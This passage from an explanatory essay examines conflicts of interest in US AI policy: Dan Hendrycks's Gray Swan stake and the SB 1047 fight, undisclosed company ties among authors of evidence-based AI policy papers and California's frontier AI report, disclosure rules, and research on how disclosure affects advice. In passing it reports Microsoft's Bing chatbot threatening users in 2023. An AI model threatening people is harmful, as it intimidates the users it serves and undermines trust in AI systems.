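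Gray Swan did not put a value on Hendrycks's stake. Supporters of the bill sometimes repeat a figure of $20 million, which comes from an error in Astral Codex Ten. It first reported that Hendrycks had given away about that much in AI company shares after the attacks on him, then corrected this in a footnote. The Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and the $20 million referred to shares in Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, that Hendrycks says he turned down.

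### What the divestment removed and what it left

After divesting, Hendrycks would no longer make money if Gray Swan grew, but he had a financial interest in the company when he spoke on 2 July. By the standard definition, this was a conflict of interest. Gray Swan had not yet launched, so legislators could not easily have learned of his interest unless he told them.

Hendrycks's financial stake in Gray Swan probably did not affect his general position on the bill. The Center for AI Safety had published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, more than a year before Gray Swan launched, and anyone who knew his views would have expected him to support a bill like SB 1047. The stake could more easily have influenced his views on details, such as how much testing the bill should require.

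Several non-financial interests remained. Hendrycks still advised Gray Swan and presumably wanted the company he had co-founded to do well. He also still ran a nonprofit devoted to reducing the dangers of AI, which had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Running such a nonprofit arguably meets Bero and Grundy's proposed tests for a conflict of interest, and selling shares does not remove that conflict.

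Hendrycks also had ties to companies that build AI. He had advised Elon Musk's xAI on safety since 2023, and TIME reported that he took a salary of $1 a year and no shares to avoid conflicts of interest. He held the post on the same terms in April 2025, according to SCAI's conference biography, *Dan Hendrycks* (2025). Musk endorsed the bill even though it would have applied to xAI if the company trained a large enough model. The same rules would have bound OpenAI, which counts against any suspicion that Musk wanted to slow down his larger rival.

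In November 2024, after the governor had vetoed the bill, Hendrycks became an adviser to Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and was then worth about $14 billion. Sharon Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, quoted him as saying that he received no shares and was paid "$12 a year instead of $1". He also said that he and Scale had been working together on research and model testing for the past year, which includes the months of the SB 1047 campaign. His token salaries make greed an unlikely explanation for his advocacy, but loyalty to colleagues or a wish to keep access to powerful people could still influence him. He would have good reason to mention both posts whenever he testifies on a law that affects xAI or Scale.

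### What the opponents had at stake

The companies that the bill would have regulated had the most obvious interest. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as did trade associations such as the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. Meta told lawmakers that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). These companies had little need to disclose their interest, because their names were on the letters. The same was largely true of Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. Lovely (2024) reported that he asked whether the bill would end California's technology industry.

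Marc Andreessen's firm, a16z, ran the loudest campaign against the bill. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, a16z (2024) stated that it managed funds with investments in nearly 100 AI development firms. This was proper disclosure, although the firm presented it as a credential that gave it "keen insight" into the technology. To argue that the bill would burden small companies, the firm also wrote that several start-ups it funded had raised well over $100 million to train models. This also showed that the bill might cover some of its own investments.

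The firm set up a website urging voters to lobby against the bill, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. It also hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, according to Lovely's *Lies and deception*. Y Combinator organised a separate letter from founders. Its chief executive, Garry Tan, dismissed a list of the bill's supporters with links to effective altruism as "EA just doing EA things", Fortune (2024) reported. Tan was not a neutral judge of other people's motives, because Y Combinator invests in start-ups.

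Fei-Fei Li's case is less straightforward. She is a Stanford computer scientist whom the press often calls the "godmother of AI". In a Fortune opinion article of 6 August, Li (2024) argued that the bill would damage start-ups, universities and open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify). Neither the article nor its author note mentioned that Li was co-founder and chief executive of an AI company, World Labs. According to Fortune's later profile *Fei-Fei Li*, the company raised $230 million in initial funding, and a16z was one of the three lead investors.

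Other people then relied on Li as an independent academic. CalChamber's *'Godmother of AI' Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* promoted her article the next day and identified her by her Stanford post. Members of Congress cited her in a letter opposing the bill. So did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who called her "one of the top AI thinkers globally". Lovely pointed out that OpenAI cited Pelosi and the members of Congress in its own letter. A legislator who counted all of these as separate expert opinions would have counted Li's several times, the mistake the philosopher Goldman illustrated with the guru and his followers.

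Li's financial interest in defeating the bill was probably small. A training run costing $100 million would have used more than 40% of World Labs' initial funding, so the bill was unlikely to cover the company soon. One of her main arguments was that the bill would harm academic and public-sector research, and she had urged President Biden to take a "moonshot mentality" towards AI education and research. A more plausible concern is that she would hesitate to contradict an investor that was campaigning hard against the bill. One added sentence about World Labs would have let readers judge how much that mattered. The omission came up again in a dispute over a later policy paper.

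Hendrycks and Li both spoke publicly about the bill without prominently mentioning the companies they had helped found, Gray Swan and World Labs respectively. Hendrycks's omission needed more explanation because he had a more direct interest in the bill and more influence on its text. But he gave up his stake in Gray Swan within days of the criticism, while Li kept her post at World Labs.

SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the AI industry and another for an expert in AI safety. Its conflict-of-interest rule would have barred members from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated. That would probably have excluded a partner at a16z, but it would not have excluded someone who had spent a career warning about AI. Members would also have had to be free of "direct and indirect external influence", a phrase broad enough for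 people to dispute the eligibility of employees of almost any funded organisation.

### The letters in support

About 80 academics signed the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. They disagreed about which risks were most serious, but all wanted Newsom to sign the bill. They argued that companies had already promised to test their models, and that competition would tempt them to break those promises unless the law required testing. They conceded that the bill might make developers think harder before releasing open models, but said this "would not be a bad thing".

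Nearly half of the signatories were doctoral students. Many AI doctoral graduates go to work for companies, so these students took some risk by signing, with no obvious financial reward. Several senior signatories had relevant non-financial interests that were not apparent from their university titles. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre signed as physicists, but both also helped lead the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who signed as Oxford academics, had helped found effective altruism. These ties were publicly known, as was Li's company, World Labs. A reader who thinks Li should have named her company should also want Tegmark to name his institute, even if a nonprofit post is usually a weaker reason for doubt than part-ownership of a company.

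Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo (2024), wrote in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely. They said OpenAI had demanded that they permanently give up the right to criticise it or lose vested shares worth millions of dollars. They also accused the company of breaking its own safety procedures when it released GPT-4 in India. OpenAI replied that they had mischaracterised its position and that it wanted federal rules instead of a patchwork of state laws, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill*.

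Supporting the bill went against Saunders and Kokotajlo's financial interest if they still held OpenAI shares. Even if they didn't, they had made it harder to get another job in the industry. They had also fallen out with OpenAI, their former employer, and a grievance can bias people as money can. Their letter is most useful where it gives facts that others can check, such as the terms of the exit agreement. It also shows some independence from the safety groups' allies, because it praised Anthropic's approach to the bill but objected to some of the amendments Anthropic had obtained.

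More than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic also supported the bill, according to Lovely. All but the Anthropic staff were publicly disagreeing with their employers about a law that could cost those employers money. Their support is among the stronger testimony on either side, although the signatories were probably more worried about AI than most of their colleagues.

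The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a good example of disclosure. He began *In Support of SB 1047* by saying that he had just finished two years on leave at OpenAI and, unlike some former staff, had never been offered shares.

### What happened to the arguments

People disagreed about what the bill required as well as about each side's interests, and anyone could check the requirements by reading the bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) compared four common criticisms with its text.

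| Criticism | What the bill required at the time | How the legislature changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers would have to prove their models safe | "Reasonable assurance", which explicitly did not mean certainty | Replaced this with "reasonable care" |
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Penalties for perjury, which requires a deliberate lie | Removed perjury and relied on civil liability |
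| A "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI | Ability to shut down modified copies only if the developer controlled them, but no such limit for the original model | Added the same limit for the original model |
| The bill would cover start-ups and students | A $100 million minimum for training, but no dollar minimum for fine-tuning | Added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning |

The first two criticisms, as usually stated, were false. Y Combinator's letter claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener (2024) called this "categorically false" in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. But a16z made a better argument in its August letter. It argued that company officers would have to swear to vague statements about how likely and how serious various disasters were. Their lawyers would tell them to list every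 imaginable risk, and the state would learn very little from the resulting documents. The fact that perjury requires a lie does not answer this argument.

Li's claim about the kill switch was exaggerated but had some basis in the bill's text. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus told her the requirement did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control, and Wiener said an amendment had made this "crystal clear". But the amended definition still included "a covered model" without requiring that the developer control it. Brookings therefore considered this criticism ambiguous, while Lovely called it false. Marcus, an emeritus professor who signed the academics' letter, disputed Li's claims one by one and assumed she had written in good faith. Legislators could check his reply against the bill without knowing anything about World Labs.

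The claim about start-ups was mostly wrong. a16z argued that three existing models already exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 calculations, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered, and no such model existed yet. The firm was right, however, that the fine-tuning rule had no dollar minimum. If 10^26 calculations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 would cost about $30 million, and less as computing became cheaper. The legislature later added a dollar minimum to the rule.

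Some amendments responded to real flaws in the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, whose members had an obvious interest, pointed out that one version let developers claim an exemption for harmless models but required them to decide whether a model was harmless before training it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the objection and removed the exemption. This probably disappointed the Chamber, because every developer of a covered model would then have to follow the full rules.

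Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated, won the most important concession. At its request, the legislature amended the bill so that the attorney general could not sue over careless safety practices until harm had occurred or was imminent. Brookings thought this greatly weakened the bill. Anthropic then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance. Its support was partly a statement against interest, because the bill would still have imposed costs on the company, though Anthropic had already helped to lower them.

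Opponents also predicted that companies would leave California. Wiener replied that moving would not help them, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. Saunders and Kokotajlo added that OpenAI had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act and had not left. The veto prevented a direct test of the prediction, but Astral Codex Ten suggested an indirect one. On the day before the veto, prediction markets gave the bill a 33% chance of becoming law. If investors had expected it to ruin the industry, AI shares should have jumped when Newsom vetoed it. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft instead rose by about 0.5% on average, roughly the same as the overall market.

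The test can rule out only large effects. If the bill would have reduced the value of these companies by 3%, a 33% chance of its passing would have lowered their share prices by about 1%. A recovery of that size is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading. The test is also of little use for start-ups, which are not on the stock market.

### The veto

The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, both in late August, more than a month after the Gray Swan story. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said that the bill ignored whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on more evidence. But he agreed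 with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Newsom did not mention Hendrycks, Gray Swan, effective altruism or anyone's motives, and he did not repeat the claims about jail or the kill switch. His complaint about thresholds resembled one in Li's article, which had called them arbitrary, but Li worried that the bill would restrict too much, while Newsom suggested that it might protect too little. Astral Codex Ten found his reasoning so implausible that it looked for other explanations, and pointed to Ron Conway, a wealthy technology investor who had donated $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall election and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. That is a possible motive, but the blog had no direct evidence that it determined Newsom's decision.

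The attack on Hendrycks probably did not change the outcome. The bill passed comfortably after the story appeared. Senate votes against it rose from one in the spring to nine in August, but Google, Meta, OpenAI, a16z and prominent Democrats in Congress campaigned against it over the same months. The governor's veto message did not mention the accusation, but that is only weak evidence that it had no effect on him, because a governor need not list all his reasons. The clearest effect of the accusation was that Hendrycks gave up his shares.

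The false claims about the bill had more effect on its text. According to Brookings, the legislature changed some provisions partly to calm opposition caused by misconceptions. Li's undisclosed interest may also have mattered more than Hendrycks's, because politicians used her reputation as an independent academic to justify opposing the bill. It is impossible to tell whether they would have found another expert if they had known about World Labs.

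On the day of the veto, Newsom named Li as one of the experts who would advise California on AI. In December, Martin Casado, a partner at a16z and one of the bill's most forceful critics, said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the conversation about regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*). Wiener tried again the next year with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed.

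## Undisclosed company ties in a paper on evidence-based AI policy, and the rules on disclosure

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to settle the dispute over SB 1047 five days before Newsom vetoed the bill. Its seventeen authors were well-known academics, including Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill, and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton critic of both utopian and doomsday predictions. For each author, the paper listed only a university or research institute. Five months later, three other academics alleged that five of the seventeen also had ties to AI companies.

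### What the paper asked of legislators

Bommasani and colleagues described two extreme camps, one demanding strong regulation to prevent catastrophes and the other no regulation at all. They offered a third approach, in which "highly committal" policy would have to meet "a high evidentiary standard", but they defined neither phrase. Presumably a ban on releasing a model is highly committal and a duty to register one is not, but SB 1047 contained both kinds of rules. They cited the bill as an example of disagreement about evidence but did not say whether it met their standard.

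They set five priorities: understanding the risks, making AI companies more transparent, detecting harm early, developing defences, and reducing the divisions among researchers. They wanted studies of risk to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds to existing technology. If a chatbot tells a would-be poisoner only what a search engine would, its marginal risk is small, however dangerous the information is. They also wanted researchers and policymakers to agree in advance on a blueprint of policy responses to possible events, such as a model gaining a specific dangerous ability. People can agree on a response even if they disagree about whether the event will happen.

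Bommasani and colleagues expected much riskier models in the near future, wanted early warning systems as soon as possible, and thought a public register of powerful models might help, so their position was not simply the AI industry's. But opponents of a bill could easily quote the sentence about a high evidentiary standard.

### The charge of undisclosed interests

In February 2025, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, published *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. A footnote in it lists the five authors and their companies. The table's last column shows whether a later version of the paper, in the journal *Science*, mentioned each tie.

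| Author | Institution given in 2024 | Company role | Mentioned in *Science* in 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fei-Fei Li | Stanford | Co-founder of World Labs | Yes |
| Percy Liang | Stanford | Co-founder of Together AI | Yes |
| Ion Stoica | Berkeley | Co-founder of Databricks and Anyscale | Yes |
| Joelle Pineau | McGill | Vice president of AI research at Meta | No |
| Gaël Varoquaux | Inria | Co-founder of :probabl | No |

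A note added to the paper's website in October 2024 said that several authors had "unlisted affiliations" and were giving only their personal views. The three critics pointed out that the note did not name the companies. They considered the omission a breach of research ethics, because a policymaker might read the paper very differently after learning who had written it.

The critics were right that the paper should have named the companies. Meta had lobbied against SB 1047, and one of its vice presidents was advising legislators to demand strong evidence before passing such laws. A legislator's aide who read the paper would have seen only "McGill University". But the critics went too far in calling the ties "conveniently hidden", because Pineau's job was well known in the field and Stoica's public biography names his companies. The five interests also differed greatly in size. Meta trained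 some of the world's largest models, while :probabl is a small French company built around a free software library.

The ties are weak evidence that the advice was biased. Two of the other authors, Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which called for much stronger protection against harmful AI systems. Narayanan had made similar arguments about evidence in a book. Their participation suggests that a person did not need a company stake to accept the paper's conclusion.

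The omission may have more to do with the paper's format than with a wish to conceal the ties. Stanford Law School lists the 2024 paper as a blog posting, and the paper appeared on its own website. No journal editor asked the authors to fill in a disclosure form.

### What changed in *Science*

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) published a new version of the paper, *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, in *Science* on 31 July 2025, with three more authors. This time an editor asked for disclosures, and the acknowledgments list outside roles for ten of the twenty authors, including eight with roles at for-profit companies.

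These disclosures included ties that the critics had not mentioned. Sanjeev Arora worked part-time at Meta, Yejin Choi was a consultant to the chipmaker Nvidia, Sanmi Koyejo had co-founded the start-up Virtue AI, and Dawn Song had founded Oasis Labs and worked with Virtue AI. All four had signed the 2024 paper, so with the original five, nine of its seventeen authors had a company tie at some point. The acknowledgments do not give start dates for these roles, so they do not show how many of the nine had ties in September 2024.

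The disclosures still left out Pineau and Varoquaux, two of the five people in the original charge. Pineau had left Meta about two months before publication, which may be why the list omits her, although it does include a past consultancy of Choi's. The list also omits Varoquaux's role at :probabl.

Readers cannot always tell from a company's name whether it would gain or lose from regulation. Virtue AI, where Koyejo, Song and Liang all had roles, sells tools for testing and securing AI models. A law requiring companies to test their models could bring it customers, much as SB 1047 might have done for Gray Swan. Liang also had a stake in Together AI, which rents out computing power and runs open models. Strict rules on open models could harm that company.

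Bommasani and colleagues praised the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review of the evidence by 96 experts, and wrote that these experts "are not affiliated with industry". But Liang and Song were among the 96, and the acknowledgments of the *Science* article list their companies. Their statement is true only if "affiliated" means employed mainly by a company.

The new version also changed the argument. It dropped the phrase about a high evidentiary standard, warned that people had sometimes used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and cited the critics' paper. It recommended that governments require large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, especially to the public, and recommended legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. It also recommended that outsiders who test a model before release disclose whether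 the developer is paying them and whether they are free to publish bad results.

None of the authors appears to have publicly explained why the first version left out the company ties. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, the lead author, accepted that demands for evidence had held back regulation in the past, but did not discuss the affiliations. He came closer to answering the critics in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), where he cited them on the industry's self-interest and acknowledged that companies fund much of NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, and help lead it. He believed the conference could manage this problem as it manages reviewers' conflicts of interest.

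That comparison is limited. A conference can keep a reviewer away from a colleague's paper because thousands of other reviewers are available, but excluding everyone with a company tie from a panel on AI policy would remove many of the people who know the most about advanced models.

### California's expert report

The same question arose in advisory work with more influence on the law. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, for advice on regulating the most advanced models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was the result. It came out on 17 June 2025, six weeks before the *Science* article.

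The California report's contributor pages list universities and institutes "for identification purposes only". They do not mention World Labs or Cuéllar's seat on the board of Inflection AI. They also list Liang and Song as senior advisers without naming their companies. Two outside reviewers are listed without an organisation. One is Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI a few months earlier. The Governor of California (2025) called Li the "godmother of AI" and listed her Stanford posts when announcing the report.

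In *Science*, Li, Cuéllar, Liang and Song disclosed company roles that the California report had not disclosed to the legislators it was meant to advise. Their roles hardly changed in the six weeks between the two publications, so the most likely reason for the difference is that the journal asked for the disclosures.

The public comments were even less open. The working group received more than 60 responses to its draft, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and nonprofits. Its form had optional questions about respondents' employer and type of organisation, but none about financial interests. The group promised not to attribute any comment, which may have encouraged frank answers but also means that readers cannot tell whether a company asked for a particular change.

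Bommasani and colleagues recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices, that outsiders verify those practices, and that the law protect whistleblowers. This does not look like advice an AI company would have paid for. They used the history of oil companies to argue that independent assessment helps avoid conflicts of interest. They took no position on any bill, though Newsom later signed SB 53, which contains some of these ideas. Listing the contributors' own interests would have taken half a page and made the advice harder to attack.

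### Does asking for more evidence delay regulation?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that existing evidence about AI is biased, for several reasons. This was the critics' main argument, and it did not depend on the five affiliations. Companies choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed it but never published a full account of what had gone wrong. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory. There is also no data on a disaster that has never happened. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. A legislature that waits for proof may therefore be relying on companies to produce evidence against themselves.

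The three critics concluded that governments should start with laws that produce evidence. They distinguished substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They listed fifteen process rules for AI, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. They argued that ignorance about a risk can justify postponing a ban but is a reason to require reports sooner.

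They also compared calls for evidence on AI with the tactics of tobacco and oil companies. They printed three quotations without names and asked readers to guess which came from the AI debate. One came from a doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965, one from an opponent of climate policy in 1990, and one from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047. The exercise shows that people can use the same words in very different debates, but not that they are wrong in each. A 1954 study had already found a 52% higher death rate among smokers, and the US Surgeon General had linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1964. In 2024 nobody had comparable evidence that AI models could cause mass casualties.

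The best argument for waiting is that a law based on a poor understanding may miss its target and then be hard to change. In the months after the veto of SB 1047, developers made large gains by having models do more computing when answering questions, which the bill's training thresholds did not measure. The Chinese company DeepSeek also showed that a strong model could need less computing power than expected. The California report concluded that lawmakers should not rely on training cost alone. Anyone who had said in September 2024 that the threshold needed more study could cite these developments as support.

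Evidence of danger also grew in those months. The California report cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and notes that Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that they were needed. Waiting produced better information on both sides. But much of the evidence of danger came from companies that chose to publish it, and a less open company could have withheld similar results.

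An invented example shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion a year and has a 10% chance of preventing $20 billion of harm a year. A one-year study would settle whether the harm is real. The table gives the expected benefit over ten years, minus the rule's cost.

| What the legislature does | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Passes the rule now and never reconsiders it | $10 billion |
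| Waits a year for the study, then passes the rule only if the harm is real | $17.1 billion |
| Passes the rule now and repeals it if the study finds no harm | $18.1 billion |
| Waits a year, but nobody does the study, then passes the rule anyway | $9 billion |

Waiting is better than passing a law that the legislature will never revisit, but only if someone uses the time to do the study. Acting at once and correcting the law later is better still, because this rule is cheap compared with the harm it might prevent. If the rule cost $3 billion a year, waiting for the study would be worth $15.3 billion and acting first $14.3 billion. The example supports the critics' view that a cheap reporting rule is worth passing early, while an expensive ban may be worth delaying. It does not cover a harm too large to recover from, the kind that most worries safety researchers.

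The critics understated the burden of process rules when they called the downside of requiring developers to register large models "practically negligible". One of their fifteen rules would let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, which could expose the company to expensive lawsuits. The California report adds that mandatory disclosures can face free speech challenges in US courts, and that too many reports of minor incidents could make the serious ones harder to notice. These problems are reasons to write the rules carefully, but they don't justify waiting for proof of a catastrophe.

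By mid-2025 the two groups of academics agreed on most practical points. Both wanted companies to reveal more, outsiders to test models and governments to collect reports of harm. They still disagreed most sharply about how strong the evidence must be before a government restricts what a company may build or release.

### The critics' own interests

The critics had commitments of their own. Krueger had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, and he co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell all worked on a paper arguing that auditors need more access to AI models than companies usually allow. Outside risk assessment is one of their fifteen proposed rules, so a government that adopted them would increase demand for research like theirs.

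These are mostly non-financial interests, and anyone who looked up their earlier work could find them. Funding is harder to check, because the acknowledgments in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* thank nine people for discussions but do not name a funder or say that there was none. This does not suggest that a safety donor paid for the paper, but a reader who asked the critics' own question about their paper would not find the answer in it.

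The nine people they thanked included Bommasani and Song, both leading authors on the paper they were criticising. Casper and Bommasani had both worked on the International Scientific Report. The dispute was partly among colleagues, which probably helped get some of the criticism into the later version.

### What academics must reveal

Academic journals usually have the strictest disclosure rules. On a standard form for medical journals, authors list relevant payments and relationships from the previous 36 months, and *Science* asks for financial ties and management roles that readers might see as conflicts. The journal then publishes a short statement that names the company but rarely gives the amount of money. Editors mostly rely on authors to be honest and complete.

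Rules at AI conferences vary. Accepted NeurIPS papers must disclose who funded the work and any related financial interests their authors have. Bommasani's paper on the conference says that a Stanford fellowship paid for his time. Reviewers do not see this disclosure, because the conference hides authors' identities from them. Bosten and Kleinberg noted that the main association for language technology has no such requirement for its conference authors. Most websites where AI researchers post papers before review don't require disclosure either, and legislators' staff may read a paper there long before a journal publishes it.

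Universities often collect more detailed declarations from their staff but usually keep them internal. The US House of Representatives requires non-government witnesses at hearings to disclose relevant federal grants and money from foreign governments, as well as any position as a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject. A professor would have to disclose a seat on a start-up's board, but not shares in the company or a private donor's grants that fund their laboratory.

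Some scholars want disclosure to cover everything they say in public. The Academic Society for Competition Law, whose members study monopolies and mergers, recently updated its code on paid work. Magali Eben and Giorgio Monti, who helped draft the code, told ProMarket that it gives guidance on interviews and social media posts as well as papers and talks. It also encourages members to ask for a round of disclosures at the start of a conference, and suggests that editors and reviewers declare their interests. The code does not ban paid research or treat it as shameful.

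The society cannot force journals or universities to follow its advice. When it surveyed scholars around the world, Monti was struck by how few countries had any disclosure rules for academics. He also described a bias that no individual disclosure would reveal. Companies readily pay for research on the dangers of excessive regulation, he said, but nobody outside universities pays for research on how to regulate better. (Monti began the interview by disclosing that companies sometimes pay him for legal opinions.)

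### What nonprofits and companies must reveal

Most US nonprofits file a public annual return, Form 990, with the tax authority. It shows total income and spending, senior staff pay, grants to other organisations and, for charities, the amount spent on lobbying. Charities must also tell the tax authority who gave them $5,000 or more, but they may remove donors' names from the public copy. Since 2020, many advocacy nonprofits have not had to give those names even to the tax authority.

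Readers can sometimes identify a donor from the donor's own disclosures. Private foundations must publish the grants they make, and Coefficient Giving voluntarily lists most of its own. But a person can stay anonymous by giving through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that passes on gifts at the donor's suggestion. Disclosure is also slow. With the usual extension, a gift that a charity receives in January 2026 may not appear in a public return until November 2027, long after the vote on a bill that the gift helped to influence.

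Companies report their lobbying of the US federal government every quarter in a public register. They list the lobbyists, the bills and the approximate amount spent, but not which legislators the lobbyists met or what they asked for. People generally do not have to register if lobbying takes up less than a fifth of their time working for a client, so a chief executive can visit several senators without being named. The register also excludes most spending on academic research, think tanks and advertising. Nonprofits that employ lobbyists have to register too.

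Companies listed on a stock exchange must tell investors about major risks, executive pay and large shareholders. Because securities law exists to protect investors, they have to disclose a grant to a university or a gift to a think tank only if it could affect the share price, which it seldom does at a large technology company. Private companies publish much less. Even at a listed company, only directors, top executives and the largest shareholders have to report their shares, so a researcher with $2 million in stock can write about AI law without filing anything.

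### The same brief from three authors

Suppose a state legislator receives a ten-page brief arguing that AI companies should publish their safety tests but should not need approval to release a model. The author could be a professor who owns 3% of a private AI start-up, a nonprofit that gets 80% of its income from one donor, or an employee who holds shares in a large AI company. In each case, the author posts the brief on a website and emails it to the legislator's office, so no journal's rules apply.

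| Author | What she learns from the brief | What she could find by searching | What she probably cannot find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | The university | The start-up, if its website or a journal article names the professor | The size and value of the stake |
| Nonprofit | The nonprofit's name and stated aims | Its income, salaries and lobbying costs; perhaps the size of the largest gift | The donor's name, unless the donor or the nonprofit publishes it |
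| Company employee | The employer, if the brief gives it | The company's lobbying on the bill | The value of the shares, and who approved or edited the brief |

The employee has the most obvious interest, and the legislator will probably allow for it immediately. The legislator is more likely to be misled by the professor, whose title suggests independence and who has not had to disclose anything. The nonprofit falls in between, because its name may show what it believes but not whether its staff could publish the opposite conclusion and keep their funding.

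One or two sentences in each brief would fill most of these gaps. The professor would name the start-up and say roughly what the stake is worth. The nonprofit would name any donor that supplies more than a tenth of its income and say whether that donor saw the brief before publication. The employee would mention the shares and say whether the company's lawyers or lobbyists had changed the text.

### How disclosure affects the people who give and receive advice

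Disclosure can make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

Advisers who earned more for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more for high estimates suggested about $20 when the estimators did not know about the incentive, and about $24 when they did. The estimators who knew allowed for some of the bias, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they earned less than those who did not know.

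The researchers suggested two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they say. They may also feel that they have given fair warning and are morally free to push harder, which psychologists call moral licensing. Either explanation could apply to a lobbyist who begins by disclosing that they work for an AI company.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found in *The Burden of Disclosure* that when an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would suggest that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure weakened when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. A legislature could therefore have a clerk circulate witnesses' interests before a hearing, so that nobody has to react in front of the witness.

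In other, more encouraging experiments, reported in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to refuse it, and gave less biased advice as a result. This may be the strongest argument for disclosure rules in AI policy. A professor who expects to name a start-up in every brief might decline its shares, just as Hendrycks gave up his stake in Gray Swan once people were discussing it.

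Expert readers may ignore disclosures. John and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial at a medical journal with about 1,500 submitted papers. Reviewers who saw the authors' conflict-of-interest statements gave the papers almost the same quality ratings as reviewers who did not. The reviewers may have judged the work purely on its merits, or may not have known how to use the information.

These experiments do not closely resemble a debate over an AI bill, because the advisers guessing at coins were strangers who would not meet the estimators again, and nobody could contradict them. A lobbyist who exaggerates to a legislator may need her trust again next year, and will usually face an opponent eager to point out the exaggeration. Disclosure probably does less harm in that setting, but only if the legislator also hears from someone with a different interest.

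## Who pays AI policy groups: congressional fellows, OpenAI's subpoenas and election spending

Groups that advise American politicians on AI mostly depend on donors, and the public often cannot find out who those donors are. People who dislike a group's advice therefore tend to ask who pays for it. Critics asked this about congressional staff in 2023, OpenAI about supporters of a California law in 2025, and both sides asked it during the 2026 elections.

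### Fellows in congressional offices

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, nonprofits can pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in congressional offices and federal agencies. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI developers, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

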